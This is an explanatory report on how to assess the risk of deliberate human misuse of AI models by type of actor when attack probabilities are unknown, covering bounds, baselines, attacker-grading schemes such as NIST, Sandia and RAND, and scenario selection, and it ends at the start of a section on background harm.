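# Assessing the risk of AI misuse by type of actor when probabilities are unknown

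## What the assessment is for and why probabilities are missing

A misuse risk assessment is a structured judgement about how much deliberate harm people could do with an AI model. Developers and governments use these assessments to make decisions, such as whether a company should release a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work and find flaws in software. That decision depends partly on the probability that a terrorist, a criminal gang or a government will use the model in an attack, and nobody knows that probability.

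The company still has to decide whether and how to release the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can watch for abuse and withdraw the model when something goes wrong. If it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy and alter the model where the company can't see it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls such releases irreversible. Since 2023 several developers have published frameworks for evaluating and controlling their most advanced models, though according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* these differ in how they define levels of risk and how often they require tests.

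Testing models provides only part of the information needed to assess the risk of misuse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that evaluations of leading models commonly reveal high-risk abilities in cyberattack and access to dangerous knowledge. Zhang reports that in February 2026 the developer Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. No test of the model can show whether any such programme would want that help.

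### Why nobody has the numbers

Engineers who assess accidents at nuclear plants break risk into three parts: a scenario, the probability that it happens, and the consequences if it does. They multiply probability by consequences for each scenario and add up the results:

total risk = (p₁ × c₁) + (p₂ × c₂) + …

An accident with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year and a cost of $1 billion adds $100,000 a year to the expected loss. This calculation works for pumps and valves because operators have long records of how they fail. The US National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) concluded that its committee could not do the same calculation for terrorist attacks on stored reactor fuel, because nobody knew how to draw up a complete set of attacks and because the probabilities depended on things like terrorists' motives and expertise, which the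 committee considered impossible to quantify. The committee instead examined a range of scenarios and judged qualitatively how vulnerable the storage was.

Both difficulties also apply to AI, where there is even less data. Catastrophic attacks are rare, so there are few past cases to count. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2016) found that only 26 of about 140,000 entries in a public terrorism database referred to commercial nuclear facilities. A period without attacks is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe were 63% a year, three years would pass without one about one time in twenty. To rule out a chance above 1% a year with the same 95% confidence, an assessor would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, with the same attackers and models throughout.

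Models change in less than 300 days. Each new one can do things its predecessor could not, so a record of how people abused the old model is weak evidence about the new one. Laboratory work cannot supply the missing evidence either. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes close-to-real-world tests as intractable.

Unlike faulty equipment, attackers also adapt to defences. A group that finds a reactor well guarded may attack a chemical plant instead. Attack frequencies measured before a defence was added may therefore be wrong afterwards, both for the defended target and for other targets.

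Secrecy also makes probabilities hard to estimate. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that the likelihood of misuse depends on the model and on attackers' skills, resources and intentions, which outsiders struggle to learn. Investigators mostly see the attackers who fail to hide. Public databases are also skewed by how they collect incidents. The AI Incident Database had more than 1,200 entries by late 2025, but *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) warns that it relies on journalism and so over-represents events that attract attention. Dividing its entries by the number of AI users would not give a rate of misuse.

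Some possible attacks have no estimated probability because nobody has thought of them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot conceive of all the relevant events.

The National Academies committee of 2016 agreed with its predecessor about the difficulties of estimating likelihoods, but thought that experts could still do so if they gave wide ranges and admitted that the ranges were subjective. It recalled that in the early 1970s people had also called the probabilities of reactor accidents infeasible to estimate, and that four decades of work had changed this. This is a fair point about method, but it is less reassuring for AI, which will not stay the same for four decades. People also tend to drop the range once an estimate is written down. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*,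 warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

Ignoring every risk that lacks a probability estimate is also a mistake. The UK's national risk register requires a likelihood estimate for each entry. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that this rule, along with a short time horizon and a minimum likelihood, excludes the hard-to-anticipate scenarios that AI will introduce. Assessors need a way to reason about an attack without knowing how often it happens.

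### The vocabulary

Misuse here means that a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. Hackers working for a government misuse a chatbot when they use it to write deceptive emails to defence companies. A chatbot that mistakenly gives a patient bad medical advice causes harm without being misused. Hoffmann also separates misuse from "harm by design", where both the developer and the user intend the harm, as with an app for making fake nude images of real people.

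One invented case can illustrate the other terms. It expands a simplified example from Ziosi and colleagues, in which criminals use AI to attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor type | A class of possible attackers who share a range of motives and a level of capacity | Small extortion gangs are one type, and national intelligence services are another. |
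| Motive | What an actor wants from an attack, and so which harms it would seek or avoid | The gangs want money, so they have little reason to destroy files that a victim would pay to recover. |
| Capacity | The skill, money, people, time and access an actor has before using the model | A typical gang has four members and some rented servers, and none of the four can find new software flaws. |
| Scenario | A stated path from an actor through a method to a harm, with each necessary step named | A gang collects staff addresses, deceives an employee, enters the network, locks the files and obtains a payment. |
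| Background harm | Harm of the same kind that occurs, or that assessors would expect, without the model | Gangs would extort 100 firms a year with no AI at all. |
| Baseline | The state of the world with which assessors compare the model's effect | One assessor compares the new model with no AI, and another compares it with last year's models, which bring the total to 120 firms. |
| Marginal risk | The risk a model adds over a stated baseline | If the total with the new model would be 130 firms, the model adds 30 over the first baseline and 10 over the second. |
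| Uplift | The gain in an actor's chance of success, speed, scale or damage from using the model | A gang writes in an hour the messages that used to take it a week. |
| Bound | A limit that, according to a stated argument, the risk does not exceed (or does not fall below) | The new model adds at most 40 firms a year over last year's models, because the gangs lack the people to negotiate with more victims. |

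The choice of baseline for marginal risk is contentious because the same model adds 30 victims under one baseline and 10 under another, and neither assessor has made a mistake.

### Estimates, bounds and rankings

"About 1% a year" is an estimate, and it is wrong if the true figure is 10% or 0.001%. "No more than 1% a year" is a bound, which is wrong if the true figure is 10% but correct if it is 0.001%. "Gangs are more likely than governments to do this" is a ranking, which doesn't give a probability for either.

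Suppose the company will tolerate a 2% yearly chance of some harm. A sound upper bound of 1% is enough to show that the risk is tolerable, even if nobody knows whether the real figure is close to 1% or close to zero. An upper bound of 10% leaves the question open, and it does not mean that the risk is 10%. The company can use a ranking to decide which attackers to guard against first, but not whether to release the model, since the most likely attack on the list may be very unlikely and the least likely may still be intolerable.

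The Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, wanted to estimate how often large terrorist attacks on nuclear reactors would occur, but it had almost no data. According to the National Academies, it reasoned that large attacks take so much planning that fewer than one a year occurs in the United States, and that an attack on the nuclear industry would be expected to hit only one of the 103 reactors then operating. Even if every large attack hit a reactor rather than one of the country's many other prominent targets, the average reactor would face less than a 1-in-103 chance of attack each year, or just under 1%. This estimate didn't require working out what terrorists want. However, it is an average, and a reactor beside a large city might be much more likely to be attacked.

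A bound replaces one unknown probability with premises that people can inspect, and it fails if a premise fails. Formal rules exist for combining several bounds. Bounds can also be lower limits. A successful demonstration that a model can do something dangerous sets a lower bound on its abilities, whereas a failed attempt may only mean that the testers were not skilful enough. In testimony to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, which Zhang quotes, the machine-learning professor David Krueger similarly said that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Upper bounds therefore need support from outside the model, such as facts about what attackers lack.

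### Where the method comes from

Intelligence analysts have long treated threat as a combination of capability and intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on the Cold War arms race, which put it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Because the terms are multiplied, the perceived threat is zero if either one is zero. On this view, neither a heavily armed country with no hostility nor a hostile one with no weapons is a threat. The terms motive and capacity come from this pair. Intent has no unit of measurement, so the formula is less mathematical than it looks. It does explain why a new AI model worries people, because one release can raise the capability of many actors at once, including some that already had the intent.

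Nuclear regulators instead use a design basis threat, a description of the attacker that a facility must be able to defeat. The idea has been part of US regulation since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) includes attackers who are willing to die, may have help from an insider, and may come through several entrances in separate groups. It also covers vehicle bombs on land and water and, for the first time, cyberattack. Plant operators must defend against all of these with high assurance, and the rule gives no probability for any of them.

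The Commission set the limit at the largest adversary that private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against, whatever that adversary's identity, sponsor or nationality. Some members of the public objected that the rule should assume at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The Commission disagreed. It noted that one US government report had treated that day as four separate but coordinated hijackings and another as a single act by four teams, so there was no agreed size for the attacking force even in that case.

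This procedure still relies on judgements of likelihood. The IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*, a summary from the UN's nuclear agency, describes a national threat assessment that comes first and considers how likely various actions are. Those judgements shape the choice of attacker, and the operator then builds defences against that attacker. The drawback is that attackers outside the description can seem to pose no danger. The National Academies report that when the industry assessed every US nuclear plant against a range of threats, it found that compliance with the design basis threat did not necessarily ensure negligible risk. An AI developer who borrows the idea faces the added temptation to pick an attacker that its safeguards can already stop.

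*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) was a prominent application of this kind of reasoning to AI. It drew on a workshop in Oxford and considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It left out accidents and indirect effects such as mass unemployment. Its argument started from properties of AI systems. A system that does a task more cheaply than a person lets more people afford the attack, and a system that anyone can copy lets existing attackers strike more often. Attackers also gain reason to pursue targets that were once not worth the trouble. The main example was personalised email fraud, which works better than generic fraud but takes skilled labour. Criminals therefore had to choose between quality and quantity, and automation weakens that trade-off.

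Brundage and colleagues then wrote short stories about digital, physical and political attacks. In one, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb joins a ministry's own robots, sweeps corridors with them, and explodes when it recognises the finance minister. They stressed that such scenarios were not "definitive forecasts". A story like this is useful because it shows the steps an attack would need, and somebody can then check each step. It doesn't help estimate how many such attacks to expect, or how many would have happened with an ordinary bomb.

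### The steps, and what comes out

A full assessment adds the missing comparison and ends in a decision. The steps run in this order:

1. Sort possible attackers into types by motive and capacity.
2. Write scenarios for each type, naming every step that has to succeed.
3. Set the baseline, including the harm that would happen anyway.
4. Judge the uplift at each step. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking whether the model can do the task at all, then how well it does it, and then whether anyone has used it that way in practice.
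5. Combine these judgements into a bound for each type of actor, and for all of them together.
6. Decide whether to release the model, and with which safeguards.
7. Revise the assessment when a new model, a new attack or a new defence undermines one of its premises.

The order matters most at the third step, because an assessor who judges uplift before fixing a baseline can later choose a comparison that makes the same test result look alarming or trivial.

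The finished assessment has an entry for each type of actor. The entry for the extortion gangs would include their motive and capacity, the ransomware scenario step by step, last year's models as the baseline, and the finding that the new model helps mainly with writing messages and code. It would then give the upper bound of 40 additional victims a year and the reason for it, which is the shortage of negotiators. Evidence that the model can negotiate with victims unattended would be listed as grounds for abandoning that bound. The entry would end with a decision, perhaps to release the model with monitoring for extortion, and a date for the next review.

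Some entries will have no number. Ziosi and colleagues describe several formats that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts, including a probability distribution, a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a single word such as "moderate". Using a word can be more honest when the assessor would have to invent a percentage, but readers still need to know which scenarios and which baseline it covers, and whether the assessor means it as an estimate or a bound.

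## Sorting actors by motive and capacity, and choosing scenarios

A company about to release a model can't list everyone who might abuse it, so it lists types of actor. A type is useful if its members want similar things and would get stuck at similar points in an attack, because the assessor can then make one judgement about what the model adds for all of them. If half the members of a type lack laboratory skills and the other half lack only money, the assessor should split the type, because the same model may help one half a great deal and the other hardly at all.

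Each row in the table of actors should name the type and state what its members want, what they want to avoid, what they can already do without the model, and roughly how many there are. For the capacity columns, assessors can use one of several existing schemes, mostly from cybersecurity and infrastructure protection.

### Four ways to grade an attacker

The simplest scheme divides attackers into individuals, groups and states. It is easy to understand and roughly matches the available responses, since police arrest individuals and governments impose sanctions on one another. But it is a poor guide to ability. It puts a professional virologist in the same category as a teenager if both act alone, and the world's best-funded intelligence agency in the same category as a government that can barely pay its army. The scheme is adequate for a first list or a public summary.

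The US standards agency NIST starts from nearly the same division in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). It adds organisations such as competitors and suppliers, and separates outsiders from insiders with various degrees of trust. An assessor then grades each adversary from very low to very high on three scales, including capability and targeting. Capability runs from very limited expertise and resources to the ability to sustain continuous, coordinated attacks. Targeting runs from an attacker with no particular victim in mind to one who studies a single organisation, its key employees and its suppliers.

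The third scale, intent, mixes how much damage an attacker wants to do with how careful they are. At the bottom, the attacker wants to deface or disrupt something and doesn't care about detection. In the middle, the attacker wants specific information and tries to stay hidden. At the top, the attacker wants to cripple or destroy a core function, and worries about exposure only if it would get in the way. Caution therefore doesn't rise steadily with damage, and someone who wants to destroy everything but doesn't care about detection has no natural place on the scale.

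NIST also lets assessors replace the words with numbers, using either 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 or bands from 0 to 100 in which "moderate" covers 21 to 79. By NIST's definition, these numbers don't keep their meaning in other contexts, and an adversary with a capability of 8 isn't four times as capable as one with a 2. A larger difficulty for AI developers is that NIST wrote the scales for organisations defending their own systems, so intent means intent against that organisation. Someone who wants to poison a city may have no intent against the AI company. The scales suit a hospital or a bank that wants to know who might attack it, but an AI developer who uses them has to rewrite the intent scale for each kind of harm.

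Sandia National Laboratories, which does security research for the US government, deliberately dropped motive from its categories of attacker. Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007) argued in *Categorizing Threat* that naming groups brings in assumptions from the news and leads analysts to chase the "threat of the day". They also had a practical reason. Much of what governments know about capable attackers is classified, but an intelligence agency can tell a power company to prepare for a level 3 attacker without revealing who that is. Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008) records the same change among the laboratory's own mock attackers, who had earlier used labels such as "Organized Crime" and "Foreign Intelligence".

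The Sandia matrix grades commitment by intensity (what the attacker will risk), stealth and the time available for preparation. It grades resources by technical staff, knowledge and access to restricted systems. Combinations of these grades define eight levels of attacker. A level 1 attacker has hundreds of technical staff, years or decades to prepare, and high grades for everything else. A level 8 attacker is one person or a few people with days or weeks to prepare and low grades for everything else.

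The levels in between are not strictly ordered. Level 3 has more computer knowledge than level 2, and level 7 has more people and more time than level 6. An assessor who cares only about cyberattacks might reasonably worry more about level 3 than level 2. Duggan and colleagues also describe the attributes as independent, but then observe that attackers with more technical staff will necessarily have greater intensity, knowledge and access. They assume that attackers working alone or in very small numbers will have neither high knowledge nor high intensity, because such people are unlikely to sacrifice themselves. This assumption is dangerous when assessing AI misuse, because a lone expert who is willing to die is one of the cases an assessor most needs to consider.

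In Duggan and colleagues' matrix, knowledge excludes any skill that the group finds or buys elsewhere. This definition is useful for AI because an assessor who follows it records what attackers know before they use the model, and so can't accidentally count the model's help twice. The matrix also treats money separately, as a multiplier. Money can buy skill, but hiring outsiders may make the group easier to detect.

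The research organisation RAND developed its scale for a report on protecting model weights from theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which set an approximate ceiling for each level:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Who might do this |
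|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less skill and money | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
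| OC5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Assessors can debate numbers of people, weeks and dollars more usefully than words like "sophisticated". The levels describe operations, though, and one actor may mount operations at several levels. A government capable of OC5 will spend far less than an OC5 operation requires on most targets, and according to the definitions the leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do.

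The scale leaves out motive, and its figures are for hacking. Having $10,000 and several weeks may be enough to break into a small company, but this has no obvious bearing on whether someone could grow a pathogen. Someone assessing the risk of biological weapons can copy the format but needs new figures.

An assessor might grade the extortion gang from the earlier example like this:

| Scheme | The gang's entry | What the entry leaves out |
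|---|---|---|
| Individuals, groups, states | Group | Skill, money and motive |
| NIST | Moderate capability, moderate intent, low targeting | That the gang would rather collect a payment than destroy anything |
| Sandia | Closest to level 6 | Motive |
| RAND | OC2 for most attacks, perhaps OC3 for the largest | Motive, and the number of such gangs |

Duggan and colleagues also put Joseph Konopka at level 6. Konopka recruited followers in a chat room and vandalised power substations and communications equipment, causing an estimated $2.5 million to $3 million in damage. He said he did it out of "a sense of intellectual superiority", so he probably couldn't have been paid to stop, unlike the extortion gang.

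For AI misuse, it makes sense to describe each actor's capacity in RAND's format, grade its intensity as Sandia does, and state its motive in plain words. Defining the types of actor well also matters outside the assessment, because developers write some of their capability thresholds in terms of types of actor.

### Motive as a filter

An estimate of the probability of attack combines several judgements. Wyss (2022), a risk analyst at Sandia, points out that some individual or group, known or unknown, has to exist during the period and decide that an attack can achieve the outcome they want. Motive affects that decision. The US non-profit MITRE, in its Cyber Prep framework, divides intent into the outcomes an adversary seeks, the consequences it wants to avoid, and how strongly it feels about each. People tend to forget the consequences an adversary wants to avoid, although these rule out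 more harms than its goals do.

Someone who wants money will consider extortion, fraud and theft, but will usually avoid deliberate mass killing because it earns very little and draws intense police attention. A gang that locks a hospital's files may still kill patients without wanting to, so an assessor who excludes deaths from the possible harms has confused what the gang intends with what it might cause.

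A grievance is usually against a specific target, such as a former employer, an ex-partner or a government office. People with such a grievance are more likely to attempt sabotage, harassment or violence against that target than to cause harms that spread, such as a pandemic. Some grievances grow to cover society as a whole, and this reasoning does not apply to them.

Ideology is too broad a motive for one row of the table. A movement that hopes to win public support has reasons to avoid indiscriminate killing and may prefer symbolic targets and publicity, while a sect that thinks nearly everyone deserves to die has no public support to protect. The assessor should ask whose approval each group needs.

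States want secrets, money, influence and military advantage, and they want to avoid retaliation and harm to their own people. This gives them a reason not to use a contagious weapon, which could spread to their own population. But a government that is losing a war may accept consequences it would have refused a year earlier.

If an actor wants mass death, that motive rules out almost no scenarios except those that would do too little harm. Few people have this motive, but for those who do, an assessor can find reassurance only in the limits of their capacity.

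The filter can remove a harm from a row, but the harms that remain aren't necessarily likely, since most people who want money never extort anyone. Motive is also hard to infer from behaviour. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, infer intent from the actor and the method, so they assume that a criminal group using ransomware wants a ransom. This is a reasonable shortcut for ordinary crime, but it fails if a government uses ransomware to disguise sabotage and has no plan to restore the files even if the victim pays.

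Deterrence belongs in the column for consequences to avoid. A deterred actor still wants to cause harm but expects the consequences to be too severe. Deterrence works only if someone can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. Governments have territory, trade and armies to lose, so threats can deter them. Attackers at Sandia's highest grade of intensity accept any consequence, including death, so threats have very little effect on them.

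Deterrence can also lapse without any change in motive or capacity, if a war starts or attackers find a way to hide. An entry such as "deterred while the victim can identify the attacker" is better than a zero because it records which condition someone has to keep checking. Defences may also push attackers towards other victims, which NIST calls "threat shifting".

### How many there are, and who is both willing and able

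Murray and colleagues break the risk from each kind of cyberattack into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The number of actors can outweigh large differences in skill. If 20,000 amateurs each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of succeeding in a year, and four states each had a 1-in-100 chance, the amateurs would produce an expected 0.2 successes a year and the states 0.04. RAND similarly warns that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, so if many people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score implies.

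The number of actors is hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues collected estimates from nine cybersecurity experts, who disagreed far more about AI's effect on quantities such as the number of actors than about its effect on probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability can't go above 1, while estimates of the number of new criminals have no such limit.

It is tempting to estimate how many people are able to carry out an attack, estimate how many would want to, and multiply the two fractions. This works only if ability and desire are unrelated. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, one in 1,000 has the skills for some attack, and one in 100,000 wants to carry it out. If the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.5. If skilled people are ten times less likely than this to want the attack, the number falls to 0.05. If they are ten times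 more likely to want it, the number rises to 5. The same pair of fractions is compatible with answers a hundred times apart. In general:

average of (capacity × intent) = (average capacity × average intent) + covariance

The covariance between capability and intent is positive when more capable people tend to be more willing, and negative when they tend to be less willing. The Cold War formula for perceived threat, capability times intent, is a reasonable summary for one country, but multiplying average capability by average intent for a whole population leaves out this covariance.

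The correlation between motive and capacity could be negative or positive. People who can handle dangerous pathogens have usually spent years training among colleagues who might notice something wrong, and they have careers to lose. The states with the most powerful weapons also have the most to fear from retaliation. These are reasons to expect a negative correlation. But determined people also build capacity by studying, saving money and recruiting specialists, which would make the correlation positive. An organisation that plans for ten years will end up more capable than one that loses interest after a month.

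The negative relationship between motive and capacity is the easiest to disrupt. If few would-be mass killers have laboratory skills because acquiring them takes years of ordinary professional life, then a model that supplied those skills in a week would remove both the obstacle and its effect of filtering out such people. The assessor should therefore record both that a type of actor lacks capacity and why.

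### Actors who fit no row

Insiders are hard to classify in every scheme. RAND puts a disgruntled employee at OC3 alongside major criminal groups, although the employee may have almost no money or hacking skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a company needs to invest about as much to defend against either. This grouping makes sense for a company buying security, but less sense for judging a model's effect, because the employee already has access and may need technical advice, while the gang has technical skill and needs access. It is usually better to treat insider access as an attribute that can be added to any actor, so that the table lists both a gang and a gang with an insider. Sandia's scheme allows this because it grades access separately.

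A state contractor, such as a private hacking company, may work purely for money and still attack dissidents or ministries, because its client chooses the targets. If it is also protected from arrest, the deterrence that works on ordinary criminals doesn't apply. The assessor should sort contractors by who picks the target and record their own capacity separately from what the client provides.

People who sell tools or access may never carry out the final attack. One scenario in Murray and colleagues' set concerns initial access brokers, criminals who steal access to company networks and sell it. The resulting damage appears in the buyer's row. If a model lets brokers supply twice as much access, several kinds of buyer become more capable even if none of them has used the model. The assessor should therefore give brokers their own row, note who buys from them, and count the final harm only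 once.

Some researchers' purpose is unclear. Someone who asks a model how to break into a piece of software may be trying to fix it, and the early steps look the same as an attacker's. These researchers should go in a row marked "purpose unknown", with their capacity filled in, the motive left blank, and a note of what would clarify their purpose, such as whether the software's owner gave permission. They shouldn't be counted as attackers, but if they publish what they find, they can increase the capacity of actors in other rows, much as a seller does.

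### Choosing by actor, target and route

To go from a table of actors to possible attacks, Murray and colleagues combine the actor, the target, and the route from one to the other, which cybersecurity people call the vector. They considered adding the attacker's intent and the strength of the defences, but left these out because intent seemed to follow from the actor and route, and defences from the target.

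They sorted actors by RAND's five levels, counting an actor as OC3 if its operations reach OC3 at most. They divided the sectors on official American and British lists of critical infrastructure into four groups: rich or data-heavy organisations, targets for espionage, industrial systems such as power and water, and transport with the emergency services. For attack routes, they began with seven categories from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, but found that these covered only parts of an attack. Phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords), for example, is only one step. They then worked with cybersecurity experts to define fuller routes that run through to the damage.

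Five levels of actor and four groups of targets make 20 pairs, and adding just seven attack routes would make 140 combinations. Murray and colleagues cut these down with four rules. They favoured kinds of attack that had been common, removed unrealistic ones, kept only those where they expected AI to help noticeably, and merged near-duplicates. Nine scenarios remained, from an OC1 amateur sending deceptive emails to an OC5 state stealing secrets. In two pairs of scenarios, only the size of the victim differs, so that they can use the model to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended organisations.

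This is a sensible way to narrow a vast number of possibilities to a manageable few, and other assessors can repeat it. The rules still need care when used to judge a new model, because selecting by past prevalence favours attacks that people could already carry out, and keeping only the scenarios where AI is expected to help requires assessors to judge uplift before they have studied it.

The realism rule, which excludes scenarios an actor couldn't carry out, is the riskiest. Murray and colleagues give the example that OC1 hobbyists generally can't attack critical infrastructure. NIST similarly allows an organisation to drop an event if it has found no adversary with the necessary capability. This saves time for an ordinary hospital, but an assessment of a model has to establish whether hobbyists will still be unable to carry out such attacks after the model's release. Assessors should drop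 a scenario only if the actor would still be unable to complete it with the most help the model could plausibly give.

Analysts then have to write out the steps for each combination that remains. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) first identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, these are a model with relevant abilities, the release of an agent, and mass injury and death. Chin then maps the steps between them, where most attacks would fail.

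### How severe to make the scenario

A gang's attack could close a bakery for a morning or a hospital for a month. The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of the government's assessment of serious national risks, handles this range of severity by giving every risk a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines this as the worst plausible form of the risk, after officials exclude highly unlikely variations.

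If each department chose its own level of severity, the government might compare the best case for floods with the worst case for terrorism, according to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Its conclusion would then depend entirely on how pessimistic each department was. Every department therefore has to supply a "challenging yet plausible" scenario and support it with evidence such as intelligence reports, data or precedents.

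The likelihood scores for these scenarios are easy to misread because they cover only the reasonable worst case. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, which accompanies the 2023 edition, each score gives the chance that this case will happen at least once in the assessment period, in bands from under 0.2% to over 25%. Milder versions may be much more common. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, states that reasonable worst-case scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely.

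The period over which likelihood is assessed also matters. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that the 2023 register used two years for malicious risks and five for other risks. A 5% chance is about 2.5% a year over two years but about 1% a year over five, so a terrorist attack and a flood can sit in the same band with quite different annual rates.

The UK's National Risk Register offers a method more than a ready-made list of AI scenarios, so those who assess AI misuse have to write their own worst cases. The July 2026 edition added cyberattacks on digital infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. But the minister Jarvis (2026) told Parliament, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the 2025 edition had treated AI itself as a "chronic risk".

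Assessors also have to decide what each scenario is for. A typical scenario is the right one for checking which steps attackers find difficult, but it can badly understate total harm. Suppose gangs extort 130 firms in a year, 129 of them lose $50,000 each, and one loses $50 million. The typical loss is $50,000, but the average is about $434,000, and one attack accounts for nearly 90% of the damage. Multiplying the typical loss by the number of attacks would give $6.5 million instead of the actual total of $56.45 million. Multiplying the worst loss by the number of attacks would give $6.5 billion, which is far too high as an estimate but is a valid upper bound if no attack can do more damage than the worst one.

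A severe scenario can represent its whole class only if precautions that work against it also work against the milder versions. Sometimes they do. A hospital that can run on paper records for a month can also do so for a day. In other cases, the milder version takes a different route, and the class needs two scenarios. For example, a company that has prepared for a sophisticated attack on its servers may still lose its money to a persuasive phone call.

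### Where the choice goes wrong

Adding details to a story can't make it more likely, even though the detailed version feels more likely. "A gang shuts down a hospital" includes every case of "a gang shuts down a hospital on a holiday weekend, through an old server, with help from a cleaner". If each of the three added details has a 50% chance, given the shutdown and the details before it, the detailed story is one eighth as likely as the plain one.

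*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, by Martin, illustrates catastrophes with short stories. In one, tension between the United States and China over Taiwan leads through bioweapons and drone swarms to a "60-Second War". Martin rates AI-related war in general as moderately plausible and acknowledges that the report's scores rest on intuition. A reader could easily apply the "moderately plausible" rating to the story's particular chain of events. Analysts can avoid this by building the scenario from the steps the attack requires and treating every other detail as illustrative.

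Written scenarios also draw attention away from the paths that nobody wrote down. Martin describes a 2019 survey in which researchers divided their probability among five kinds of AI catastrophe and an "Other" option. The median answer gave 20% to "Other", and the median confidence in these estimates was 2 out of 7. The survey covered far more than misuse, so the 20% can't be applied to misuse alone, but it suggests that even experts' lists may be incomplete. Murray and colleagues' list, for example, omits sabotage by the most capable states, because its only scenario for them is espionage. Adding up its nine results would therefore not give the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattack.

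A tier that is too broad hides the people most likely to succeed at an attack. Suppose a tier contains 1,000 people whose average chance of success is 0.1%. Ten of them could have a 10% chance each while the other 990 have none, and a test on randomly chosen members would probably include none of the ten. RAND partly avoids this problem by scoring each level according to the member who is best at the attack in question. This is the right choice for an upper bound, but multiplying that score by the number of people in the tier overstates the risk. It is better to put the ten in their own tier.

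### Three actors and two harms

A small table shows how these choices fit together for three actors: the extortion gang; a group of three people with $20,000 and no relevant training who want to kill as many people as possible; and a government that wants an advantage over a rival and has a modest weapons programme with a few hundred specialists.

| Actor | A hospital group loses its computers for two weeks | A contagious pathogen kills thousands |
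|---|---|---|
| Extortion gang | Keep | Drop |
| Group that wants mass death | Merge with the gang's cell | Keep |
| Government | Keep, as a wartime scenario | Keep |

The gang's attack on the hospital group is the standard ransomware case, so keeping it needs little justification. The gang's pathogen scenario is dropped for lack of motive, because nobody would pay the gang to cause an epidemic and its members could be among the victims. The gang also lacks the skill, but the assessor should record motive as the reason, since a better model might supply the skill but would not change what the gang wants. The scenario would be restored if evidence emerged that gangs had begun to sell biological materials or to demand money by threatening a release.

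The group of three might well attack a hospital, so motive doesn't rule it out. But it would have to follow the same steps as the gang, and there are far more gangs, so a separate scenario would add little. The gang's scenario can cover both only if its severe version assumes that the files are never recovered, because a gang that has been paid has a reason to unlock them and this group doesn't.

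With $20,000 and no training, the group looks incapable of making a pathogen, so a strict realism rule would exclude this scenario. The scenario stays because the group's motive fits it perfectly and a model might provide the technical knowledge the group lacks. A lack of money, materials or practical skill may still stop the group.

Fear of retaliation probably keeps the government from attacking its rival's hospitals in peacetime. That scenario should therefore start during a war, when the rival is already retaliating and the threat of more deters the government less. The pathogen also needs a scenario, despite the same fear and the danger to the government's own population, because a government can develop a weapon as a deterrent, with no plan to use it, and be in a desperate war five years later. This scenario has to start with the weapon's development, because that is where a model could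 help. The programme's specialists may already know most of what the model could tell them, in which case its marginal risk will be small, but the cell should still be filled in now because marginal risk is assessed in a later step.

A hospital employee who sells a password to the gang has no separate row in the table, because the sale belongs in the gang's cell as another way into the network. The assessor should include a line marked "other" below the three actors, so that nobody mistakes a limit on the risk from these four scenarios for a limit on the total risk.

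## Setting the baseline of harm that would happen anyway

Extortion gangs attacked hospitals before chatbots existed, and they would continue if every AI company closed. An assessor who attributes all of that harm to a new model will overstate how much harm its developer could prevent by withholding it. Each cell in the table of actors therefore needs a figure for background harm, in the same units and over the same period as the harm the model might add.

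### Measuring background harm

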